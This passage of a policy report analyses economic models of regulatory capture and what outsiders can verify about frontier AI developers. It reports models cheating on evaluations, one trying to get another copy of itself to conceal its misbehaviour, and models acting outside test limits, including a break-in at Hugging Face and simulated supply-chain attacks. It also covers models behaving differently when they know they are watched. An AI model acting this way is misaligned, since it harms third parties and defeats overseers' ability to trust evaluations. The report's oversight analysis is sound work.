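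The regulator could also allow the incumbent to buy the entrant with the best version. The incumbent would then profit from approval, so it would recommend approval whenever that version was better than the old product. In the model, the incumbent pays nothing for the entrant, because the entrant could never have won approval alone. Callander and Li concede that entrants would have no reason to innovate on these terms, and that takeovers would help only if entrants had more bargaining power.

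A monopoly or a takeover makes the incumbent's advice more useful by giving the incumbent more of the market. Neither would be necessary if an entrant could prove that its product was safe. Callander and Li say their model does not apply when firms can give the regulator hard information about outcomes. It also excludes most innovations that officials can safely try on a small scale, and those with limited, clearly identified harms that liability can deter. A trustworthy safety test would therefore help competition as well as safety, because a newcomer could rely on the test results instead of its own reputation.

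### Do frontier developers fit the model?

Frontier AI shares several features with the model. Developers know more than officials, they compete fiercely, and some mistakes could be hard to reverse. Callander and Li also argue that AI companies are willing to mislead, citing the OpenAI board's 2023 statement that its chief executive had not been "consistently candid". But that statement was about his candour with the board, so it is weak evidence about what developers tell regulators.

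In the model, only one firm has an existing business to protect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have one, and all three are also trying to replace their current products with better ones. Callander and Li expect that if several firms profit from the existing market, more of them will be credible, but each firm will judge the new technology by its own prospects. The regulator may then receive three credible opinions that disagree.

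A developer may also have less to lose than one would expect from its sales. If investors value it mainly for the models it hopes to build, the regulator could destroy most of its value by refusing to approve the next one. It would then have much the same reason as an entrant to recommend approval, even if it already has many customers.

The most doubtful assumption is that a harmful product is also unprofitable. In the model, harm occurs only when the winning version has low quality, and low quality means low profit, so the incumbent never recommends anything dangerous. But a powerful AI model could be excellent for its buyers and still help an attacker shut down a hospital. If a new AI model would bring its developer $2 billion in extra profit and cause $5 billion in expected harm to other people, the developer would gain by recommending it, so the regulator could no longer trust even an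 incumbent's recommendation to approve.

Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Callander and Li assume that the regulator is more afraid of harm than the firms are. If even the firms aren't sure how a new technology will turn out, an incumbent may recommend it because the average outcome looks good, while the regulator would reject it because of a small chance of disaster. The regulator should put more trust in an incumbent with a large existing profit, because that firm will recommend only a technology it expects to be much better.

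The model is more convincing about warnings. If a leading developer told officials that a rival's open-weight model was too dangerous to release, and they had no way to test it, they could not tell whether the developer was right or was afraid of losing customers.

Callander worries that the first successful AI companies will lobby for standards that suit their own technical approach. Later companies would have to copy that approach to avoid a political fight, and nobody would find out whether a different approach was better or safer. He hopes rivalry can help if it divides the industry politically, because competing firms may then reveal what they know. This is more optimistic than his work with Li, in which adding competitors often makes the regulator less informed. Both could be true if the firms have different things to lose, but his essay doesn't show how to create that difference.

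### Could a regulator be worth capturing?

The analysis so far has treated the regulator's preferences as fixed. But officials who spend years dealing with an industry may come to share its views. Tai (2016), in *Regulatory capture and quality*, modelled capture as this kind of shift in preferences and found that it can sometimes leave the public better off.

In his model, the industry can influence an official through rent-seeking or by producing information. Both move the official closer to the industry's view, but information also reduces uncertainty about the right policy. An industry that expects to win the official over has a reason to do more research than it would if nothing could change the official's outlook.

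An invented example shows how industry research can help even when contact with the industry biases the official. Suppose the damage from making a rule too strict or too lenient is the square of its distance from the ideal. The average damage is then the variance (how widely the official's guesses are scattered) plus the square of the official's bias. Without industry research, the official is unbiased and the variance is 100, so the average damage is 100. With it, the variance falls to 25 but contact with the industry makes the official 6 points too lenient, so the average damage is 25 + 36 = 61.

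| Official | Variance | Bias | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the public's view and can't be influenced | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Shares the public's view, influenced by research | 25 | 6 too lenient | 61 |
| Starts 6 points too strict, influenced by research | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Shares the public's view, influenced by rent-seeking | 100 | 6 too lenient | 136 |

The best official starts out more hostile to the industry than the public is, but changes position in response to research. Tai also concludes that a political leader should appoint such a person. For an AI agency, the best choice would be a sceptic who studies test data, rather than a former lobbyist or an official who refuses to meet developers. But the leader has to judge the official's starting position accurately. In the example, someone who began 15 points too strict would end up 9 points too strict, and the average damage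 would be 106, slightly worse than with no industry research.

Tai illustrates his argument by comparing two rulemakings at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The press reports he cites cover a 2004 rule that let banks take on much more debt and the commission's split vote in 2014 to approve new rules for money market funds. These funds hold short-term debt, and many investors treat them almost like bank accounts.

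Comparing two rules can illustrate a theory but is a weak test of it. Cochran, Freeman and Clark, lawyers for a large asset manager during the reform of money market funds, describe how another government body, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, affected the debate. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was therefore responding to pressure from other officials as well as from the industry. Brown (2017), in *Mutual Funds and the Regulatory Capture of the SEC*, takes a much less favourable view of the commission. He argues that fund managers, who earn over $100 billion a year in fees, have every incentive to influence it by whatever means they can.

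Tai's result depends on the industry's research being informative. If an AI developer gives officials a confident report that they can't check, they may become more sympathetic without becoming better informed. The outcome would then resemble the last row of the table, even if everyone involved saw the meetings as scientific exchange.

### Why saving money can mean less safety

Firms that keep more of their cost savings work harder to cut costs, but if nobody can check safety, they may also save money by neglecting it. In *Provision of quality and power of incentive schemes in regulated industries*, Laffont and Tirole (1991) studied this problem for a monopoly whose costs the regulator reimburses.

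A search good is one whose quality buyers can judge before they pay, and an experience good is one whose quality they discover only through use. A better search good sells more, so the regulator can encourage quality by rewarding sales. Current sales of an experience good don't reveal its quality, so the regulator has only the reimbursement rule to encourage both low costs and high quality, and these goals conflict.

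In a simple version of the problem, a firm keeps a share b of every dollar it saves. Money is measured in units of $100 million. Saving e through harder work costs the managers e²/2, so they choose e = b. Spending s on safety brings the firm s − s²/2 in future business and costs it b × s, so it chooses s = 1 − b. Each dollar of safety spending also prevents a dollar of harm to outsiders. In the table, society's net gain is the savings, future business and prevented harm, minus the cost of effort and the amount spent on safety.

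| Share of savings the firm keeps | Saved through effort ($ million) | Spent on safety ($ million) | Society's net gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Society does best if the firm keeps half its cost savings. If each dollar spent on safety prevented two dollars of harm, the firm should keep none, even though it would then make no effort to cut costs.

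AI developers keep everything they save on safety, so their situation is closest to the last row. Real developers do spend money on safety, partly because accidents may drive away customers and employees or lead to lawsuits. But this gives them more reason to prevent failures that people will notice and trace back to them than to prevent failures that harm strangers.

Reputation can help if people eventually learn whether safety claims were true. *Optimal Regulation in the Presence of Reputation Concerns* (Atkeson, Hellwig and Ordonez, 2012) models firms that must invest in quality before buyers can see it. No firm invests and the market shuts down if buyers never learn anything about the investment. When buyers do learn about it, some new firms invest to build a reputation, and simple regulation can strengthen that incentive. An AI market would be unlikely to shut down just because customers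 couldn't see how safe a model was, since they can still see whether it writes good code. Developers would be more likely to compete on the qualities customers can see and neglect the rest, including safety.

When regulators can't check safety claims, it is also hard for them to tell which developers are efficient. A developer that spends $20 million on safeguards when its rival spends $90 million may have better engineers, or it may have skipped work that no outsider would notice was missing. The case for letting efficient firms shape the rules is much weaker if regulators can't distinguish them from careless ones.

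### Costs and safety together

The table shows what influence by efficient firms is likely to do for each combination of what a regulator can and can't check. It combines several theories because no single one covers every case, and none of these economists proved the combined result.

| | Regulator can verify safety | Regulator cannot verify safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator can verify costs** | Safety improves, because officials can require the cheapest safeguard that works. Newcomers that pass can enter if they can afford the test. Secrecy earns no rents, but political power still may. Theory: Laffont and Tirole on capture; Stigler for rents from political power. | Firms can prove what they spent on safety, but not what it achieved. Officials distrust newcomers, so fewer enter. The leaders' rents come from protection, not from hidden costs. Theory: Callander and Li. |
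| **Regulator cannot verify costs** | Firms meet the standard, but it may be too lax if they have exaggerated its cost. Newcomers can prove they are safe, but leaders may press for needlessly expensive tests. Efficient firms keep information rents. Theory: Laffont and Tirole on capture; Salop and colleagues on entry. | Firms neglect safeguards that nobody can check. Fewer newcomers enter, and expensive rules can survive without making anyone safer. The leaders may gain from both hidden costs and protection. Theory: Laffont and Tirole on quality; Callander and Li and Salop and colleagues on entry. |

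The predictions about entry in the right-hand column assume a cautious regulator that rejects any model whose safety it doubts. If the regulator approves new models by default, or if no law requires approval, newcomers can enter freely, including those with dangerous products. Tai's model suggests that developers' influence could do some good even in the cases that column covers, but only if their research produces evidence that officials can assess for themselves.

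A developer can belong in different cells for different risks. An outsider may be able to check whether a model helps with a known type of cyberattack, but find it much harder to confirm that the model won't deceive its users when it has a reason to.

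## What can outsiders verify about frontier developers today?

Outsiders can check some of what frontier developers say about their models' safety, but very little of what they say about the cost of making them safe. By December 2026 an outside team was working inside Anthropic, and others had agreed to work inside OpenAI. These evaluators study how models behave and how well the companies control them. They are unlikely to be able to tell a regulator whether a safeguard that cost $90 million could have cost $20 million, so frontier AI mostly belongs in the bottom row of the two-by-two table, where the regulator can't verify costs.

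### What safety costs

Companies' public figures on safety spending are mostly promises. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. But there is no agreed definition of safety spending. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a developer could reasonably count all of that work or none of it.

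Estimates from outside the companies also depend on which jobs count as safety work. Tom's Guide repeats a claim from the film *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people are working on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 focus on safety. The second number would probably be much larger if it included engineers who build filters or protect models from theft.

Anthropic's accounts are becoming more open. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company has filed an S-1, the document American companies submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. An S-1 contains audited accounts, and a company that misleads investors in one can face heavy penalties. But American accounting rules require a company to report its total spending on research and development, not to list safety spending separately, so an auditor could approve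 the accounts without checking how much the company spent on a particular safeguard.

Some of the largest costs of safety may not appear in any accounts. When a critic, Nathan Calvin, questioned Anthropic's record, Amodei replied with a list of cautious decisions that included delaying the company's Mythos model and filtering biological content very aggressively. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions cost Anthropic a lot. The cost of a delay is the extra profit the company would have made without it. If a new model would have earned $100 million a month, and customers spend $60 million a month on the old one while they wait, a two-month delay costs $80 million. Only the developer has the forecasts behind that figure, and it can adjust them to understate or exaggerate the cost.

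Outside evaluations are among the few safety measures for which someone other than the developer knows the cost. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their makers, will place six people at OpenAI for four months. At an assumed $25,000 per person per month, their labour would cost $600,000. The full cost would be higher, because OpenAI also has to provide computing power, security and staff time.

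Regulators have only limited powers to demand cost figures from developers, and the EU's are the strongest. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024) explains that the EU's AI Office can ask a developer for information, evaluate its model or appoint independent experts to do so, require safeguards, and impose fines. These powers exist to check compliance and risk, so a developer might argue that its costs are irrelevant. The AI Office would have a stronger case for asking if the developer had claimed that a safeguard was too expensive.

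California's SB 53 requires developers to produce safety frameworks and incident reports, but not to disclose what these cost. The state has also sued OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the industry. Either could force companies to hand over internal records. But investigators will ask for what their case needs, and much of what they receive may stay confidential.

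### What models can do

Outsiders find it easiest to test a model's capabilities, because they can set it tasks and count how many it completes. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on 95 short cybersecurity tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also completed the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in two of ten attempts.

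This information is fairly solid because a government laboratory ran and marked the tests, but it is imprecise. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 3% and 56%. A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one, because the model might have done better with different tools or instructions. Paskov and colleagues cite studies in which changing only the wording of a question substantially changed the result.

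Sometimes a model's behaviour makes a test result unusable. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete 50% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task forbade. METR detected such cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted those attempts.

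| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate for GPT-5.6 is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the model would rank below Claude Mythos on the lowest estimate, while the highest equals nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. If a law required extra safeguards for models with estimates above 50 hours, whoever decided how to count cheating would also decide whether the law applied to GPT-5.6.

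METR said none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores from OpenAI. That judgment is probably sensible, but it depends partly on the developer's own results.

The tasks themselves can also be faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct answers. That is 16% of the full set. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Faulty tests lower models' scores and familiar problems raise them, so we can't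 correct the scores by adjusting them all in one direction. OpenAI could find these faults because the problems were public, and outsiders would struggle to audit a secret test for biological weapons in the same way.

Developers report many of their results in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. A system card may combine outside tests with claims that only the developer has checked. For example, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the company's judgment that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Outside assessments can also include such claims. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on METR's own tests, system cards, and information from the four companies that took part. A claim that appears in an independent report may therefore not have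 been checked independently.

### What models choose to do

Establishing whether a model will stay within its instructions is harder than establishing whether it could break into a network, because the tester has to create a situation in which it might misbehave and make clear enough what the model is forbidden to do.

UK AISI discovered this by accident. In 122 runs of a cybersecurity test, it found 19 cases, spread across 10 runs, in which a model acted outside the test's limits. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in a single run. This implies that Mythos 5 crossed the limits in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%).

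We can't tell from the figures how often either model would knowingly disobey. According to OpenAI, the testers had named the systems that the models could attack, but had not told the models exactly how they could use the open internet. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that explanation, but UK AISI also accepts that the lack of exact instructions may have contributed.

In September 2026 UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rate as 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested a pre-release version and switched off OpenAI's classifiers, which detect and block dangerous cyber activity.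 The result is good evidence that the newer model is more likely to go beyond its task in this simulation, but it doesn't measure how often the public version would do so with the classifiers on.

A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a model is willing to deceive its developer, and we have a test that would expose such a model 90% of the time. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 2%. But if a deceptive model would recognise the test 80% of the time and behave perfectly whenever it did, the test would expose it only 18% of the time, and a pass would lower the chance only to 17%.

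In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research mentions its earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested or watched. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and learned from OpenAI that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had caught and reported it, and thought OpenAI would probably also notice something worse. It warned that it might worry *more* if a later model misbehaved much less, because the model might only have learned to hide it. A regulator that rewarded clean test results could make this problem worse, since a developer can get them by training a model to behave well or by training it, even unintentionally, not to be caught.

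### Safeguards and security

To find out how much a safeguard helps, testers need to try the model with and without it. OpenAI gave METR access to both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version. Few outsiders get this kind of access to a closed model. With an open-weight model, anyone can remove the safeguards, so a test that leaves them on may reveal little. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Llama 3. Meta tested whether the model would produce harmful content when asked, but not what it would do after someone had cheaply retrained it to ignore its restrictions.

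Developers also use monitors, which watch a model's work inside the company and report suspicious behaviour. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR has stress-tested OpenAI's monitors and has provisionally agreed to do so again. Such a test can prove that a monitor misses something, but if the monitor catches every attempt, we know only that it can detect the methods the testers thought of.

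Outsiders know least about security. A developer can't publish a full description of its defences without helping attackers, and outsiders often learn of a weakness only when it causes an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered four days later that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic's models also reached real organisations' systems from test environments that should have been sealed off.

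Even an investigation invited by the developer can leave a lot unchecked. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit examined the Hugging Face incident, spending six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Their report was far better than OpenAI's account alone, but we can't treat it as a complete audit.

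California alleges in its lawsuit that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI. OpenAI can challenge that number in court. If the case goes to trial, witnesses may have to testify under oath about incidents that no voluntary evaluation would have covered.

Developers have a legitimate reason to limit access, because every outsider with a company laptop is another possible route for theft. Evaluators can have security problems too. After the models acted outside its test, UK AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. In October it published an update on its improvements and the remaining work.

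### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider who tests only the finished model will miss problems that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. The danger a model poses also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model.

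Evaluators embedded in a company can examine these things directly. In September 2026, Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators at Anthropic access similar to that of employees, as the first step in a wider plan to slow AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

Anthropic had started embedding outside evaluators by 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI's terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's, as the table shows.

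| Evaluator | Scope and timing | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Broad risk assessment by six people, under way since October | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Narrow investigation only | Anthropic must approve publication |
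| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control; six people for four months | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI has authorised | OpenAI can have confidential evidence redacted, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour; six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected evaluations | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |

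OpenAI also intends to let METR examine its largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards). METR would set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies how models work internally. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role looks more like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

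Developers choose their evaluators, and OpenAI must also approve each staff member Transluce sends. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this lets OpenAI screen for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but a company could use the same power to keep out a persistent critic.

Outside evaluators are funded in different ways. Anthropic pays Accenture directly but has discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment. Accenture's position is the most awkward, because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture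 may be large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it still has something to lose by displeasing Anthropic. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing other significant business ties of this kind.

Evaluators' access to employees is just as contentious. If someone at OpenAI who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that employees help evaluators find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

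Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which could weaken the interviews even if OpenAI allows more of them.

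The rules on publication are more generous. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so publicly. A refusal might suggest that OpenAI has something to hide, as in the unravelling argument, but readers can't be sure as long as OpenAI could plausibly be protecting a trade secret.

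Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme because the company started it voluntarily, but says it does not fulfil Altman's promise, which seems right. The agreements could still produce useful evidence, and Transluce expects a more complete assessment in early 2027, although the two sides haven't settled the details.

### How independent is METR?

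METR is the most important evaluator because it works with both companies and has the deepest access to Anthropic. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of "pretending METR is independent when it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

The published evidence for this charge is thin. A Townhall column that quotes Sacks approvingly points out that the Anthropic investors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also fund AI safety groups, but it does not identify a donation from either man to METR. Its author, Erick Erickson, says that Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of it. The concern is still reasonable. AI safety is a small field in which people often know one another and move between companies, charities and evaluators. The review of cultural capture among regulators found that such closeness can bias people who have taken no bribe.

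METR's main defence is its stated policy of not accepting payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. In 2024 it announced about $17 million from the Audacious Project, which collects large donations for charities. METR's funding policy addresses the suspicion that Anthropic buys favourable reports. It doesn't fully answer Sacks, because a donor who owns shares in Anthropic could influence METR without the company paying anything. METR could settle much of the dispute by publishing each large donor's financial interests in AI developers, along with any close ties between its evaluators and the companies' staff.

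METR's published work gives some reason to trust it, because it has criticized wording that a reviewer loyal to Anthropic would probably have accepted. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The confidential version of the report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just under two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated from the confidential data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

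Mowshowitz reports that METR questioned Anthropic's methods but agreed that the risk was low. Readers can't fully check that conclusion because they can't see all the evidence. For an earlier review, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February risk report, and a draft of an internal review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. In it, METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on confidential evidence.

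A biased evaluator could also help Anthropic by being harsh on its rivals. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR described the cheating in detail but praised OpenAI's monitoring and willingness to share information about incidents. METR disclosed that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI's right to block conclusions seems a more serious limit on that report than any friendship with Anthropic.

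### Which claims are hard information?

Most claims about frontier AI are not yet hard information, which a developer can hide but can't forge.

| Claim | Status in December 2026 | What would make it harder to fake |
|---|---|---|
| A released model can complete a specific dangerous task | Hard, if an outsider ran the test | Other laboratories repeating it |
| A safeguard failed, or a model broke into a real system | Hard, once an outsider has confirmed it | Prompt access to the original records |
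| Misbehaviour is rare during training and internal use | Soft, but could become hard | Evaluators choosing their own sample from complete records |
| The company followed its own safety framework | Soft, but could become hard | Dated records and private interviews with staff |
| A safeguard or test cost a certain amount | Soft, but could become hard | A common definition of safety spending and an audit |
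| A delay cost a certain amount in lost profit | Soft | Little, because it depends on a forecast |
| A model will not deceive people when it has reason to | Soft | Better methods than testing behaviour alone |

How much an outside evaluator can verify about misbehaviour during training depends on who chooses the records it examines. Suppose the evaluator draws 3,000 records at random from a training run and finds no misbehaviour. If it can reliably recognise misbehaviour, then probably less than about 0.1% of the run's records contain any. If the developer chooses the 3,000 records instead, the evaluator learns almost nothing about the rest. A dishonest developer could also remove records before the evaluator draws its sample, but the evaluator could look for gaps by comparing the records with the computing time used.

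METR's agreement with Anthropic could make this kind of check possible. At OpenAI, Transluce will be able to study at least one internal-only model but can publish results only about released ones. Its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee may therefore receive reliable information about a dangerous model while regulators and the public still have only OpenAI's own statements.

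## How have frontier developers influenced safety rules?

Frontier developers have more often helped to weaken or block binding safety rules than to win rules that shut out their rivals. Anthropic has usually been more willing than OpenAI, Google or Meta to accept state laws. It is hard to tell how much difference any company made, because officials rarely say whose argument persuaded them, and a company may ask for a change that legislators would have made anyway.

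### What experts told interviewers

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews about American AI policy in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a congressional staffer, academics and think-tank researchers, but nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

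| Channel | Interviews that named it (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warning that regulation would lose America an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of a model's training data |
| Status | 7 | Claiming that only people who build AI understand its risks |
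| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Supporting candidates who oppose regulation |

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems officials discuss and how they measure them. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, because they know the statistics far better than officials do and can easily produce more. A developer has the same advantage when only it can verify a safety claim.

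Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI rules to limit competition. One of them thought this wasn't yet a goal because developers had not made much money from their products, a reason that is now out of date. Another said barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars anyway.

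The interviewees also disagreed about why a company might ask for regulation. One thought some companies sincerely cared about public safety. The former staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. This resembles the raising-rivals'-costs account.

Interviews are a good way to learn about private meetings and other contacts that leave no public record. But Wei and colleagues did not choose their experts at random, and seeing the list may have reminded them of channels they would not otherwise have mentioned. The numbers show how many experts thought a channel was important, but they don't measure how much it changed any rule. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured, and there was very little AI regulation to capture at the time.

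### What news reports show

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for corporate influence in 100 news articles. Of these, 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and 75 were Reuters articles from around the time of the EU's final negotiations on the AI Act and three international AI summits. Two people labelled each article using a list of 27 patterns of influence, such as lobbying, retaliating against critics and funding research. They found 249 instances.

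The two readers often disagreed at first. They chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles, some of the same patterns for 44 and none of the same for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. This makes the final labels more reliable, but another pair of readers might well have reached a different total.

The results also depend heavily on which articles the researchers chose. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but 3% of those from Reuters. Companies probably didn't lobby less during the period Reuters covered. Reuters may have written about other things, and lobbying is easy to miss because much of it happens in private.

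Some of the 27 patterns would not count as regulatory capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires industry to have moved policy away from the public interest. Examples include exaggerating what a technology can do and disregarding existing laws, which appeared in 17% of the articles. A company that breaks copyright law may do serious harm without changing any rule. The study also covers large technology companies such as Apple and Amazon as well as frontier developers. Birhane and colleagues say their results don't show whether any of these tactics affected regulation.

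Comparing what a company asked for with how the text changed can help show whether the company influenced a rule, but even when the two match perfectly, the change might have happened anyway. Suppose legislators had a 60% chance of removing a clause without hearing from a company, and the company's letter raised that to 90%. If they remove the clause, there is only a one in three chance that the letter made the difference. The evidence is stronger if few others wanted the change, or if the person who drafted the rule said why it was made.

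### Altman's call for licensing

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the development of AI above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. He also suggested safety standards and independent audits, and said the rules shouldn't hold back smaller companies. IBM's representative at the same hearing opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead.

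Two senators proposed a licensing system in September 2023, but Congress did not enact it. President Biden's executive order that October required developers to tell the government about their largest models and share safety test results, but did not require them to get permission before releasing the models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In 2022, OpenAI privately told European officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents that Time magazine obtained. Wei and colleagues cite Time's report as an example of companies supporting regulation less in private than in public.

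Altman later changed his public position too. In March 2025 OpenAI offered to cooperate with the government in exchange for regulatory relief, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). Two months later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By September 2026 he was again calling for regulation and independent testing before release.

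Altman may have had good reasons for each change, since the models and the politics differed each time. No licensing law followed his 2023 testimony, and OpenAI opposed mandatory approval as its business grew and it had more market share to protect. Both facts weaken the case of critics who cite the testimony as proof of regulatory capture.

### California's two attempts

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. A new state agency would have overseen the developers, and the attorney general could have sued a company before any harm occurred.

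Anthropic wrote to legislators in July that it would support the bill if they dropped the new agency and relied more on holding companies responsible after a disaster than on punishing them beforehand. In August the legislature removed the agency and restricted penalties in cases where no harm had occurred. It also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". Wiener said the amendments addressed the main concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. This is strong evidence that Anthropic influenced the text, although others also asked for changes.

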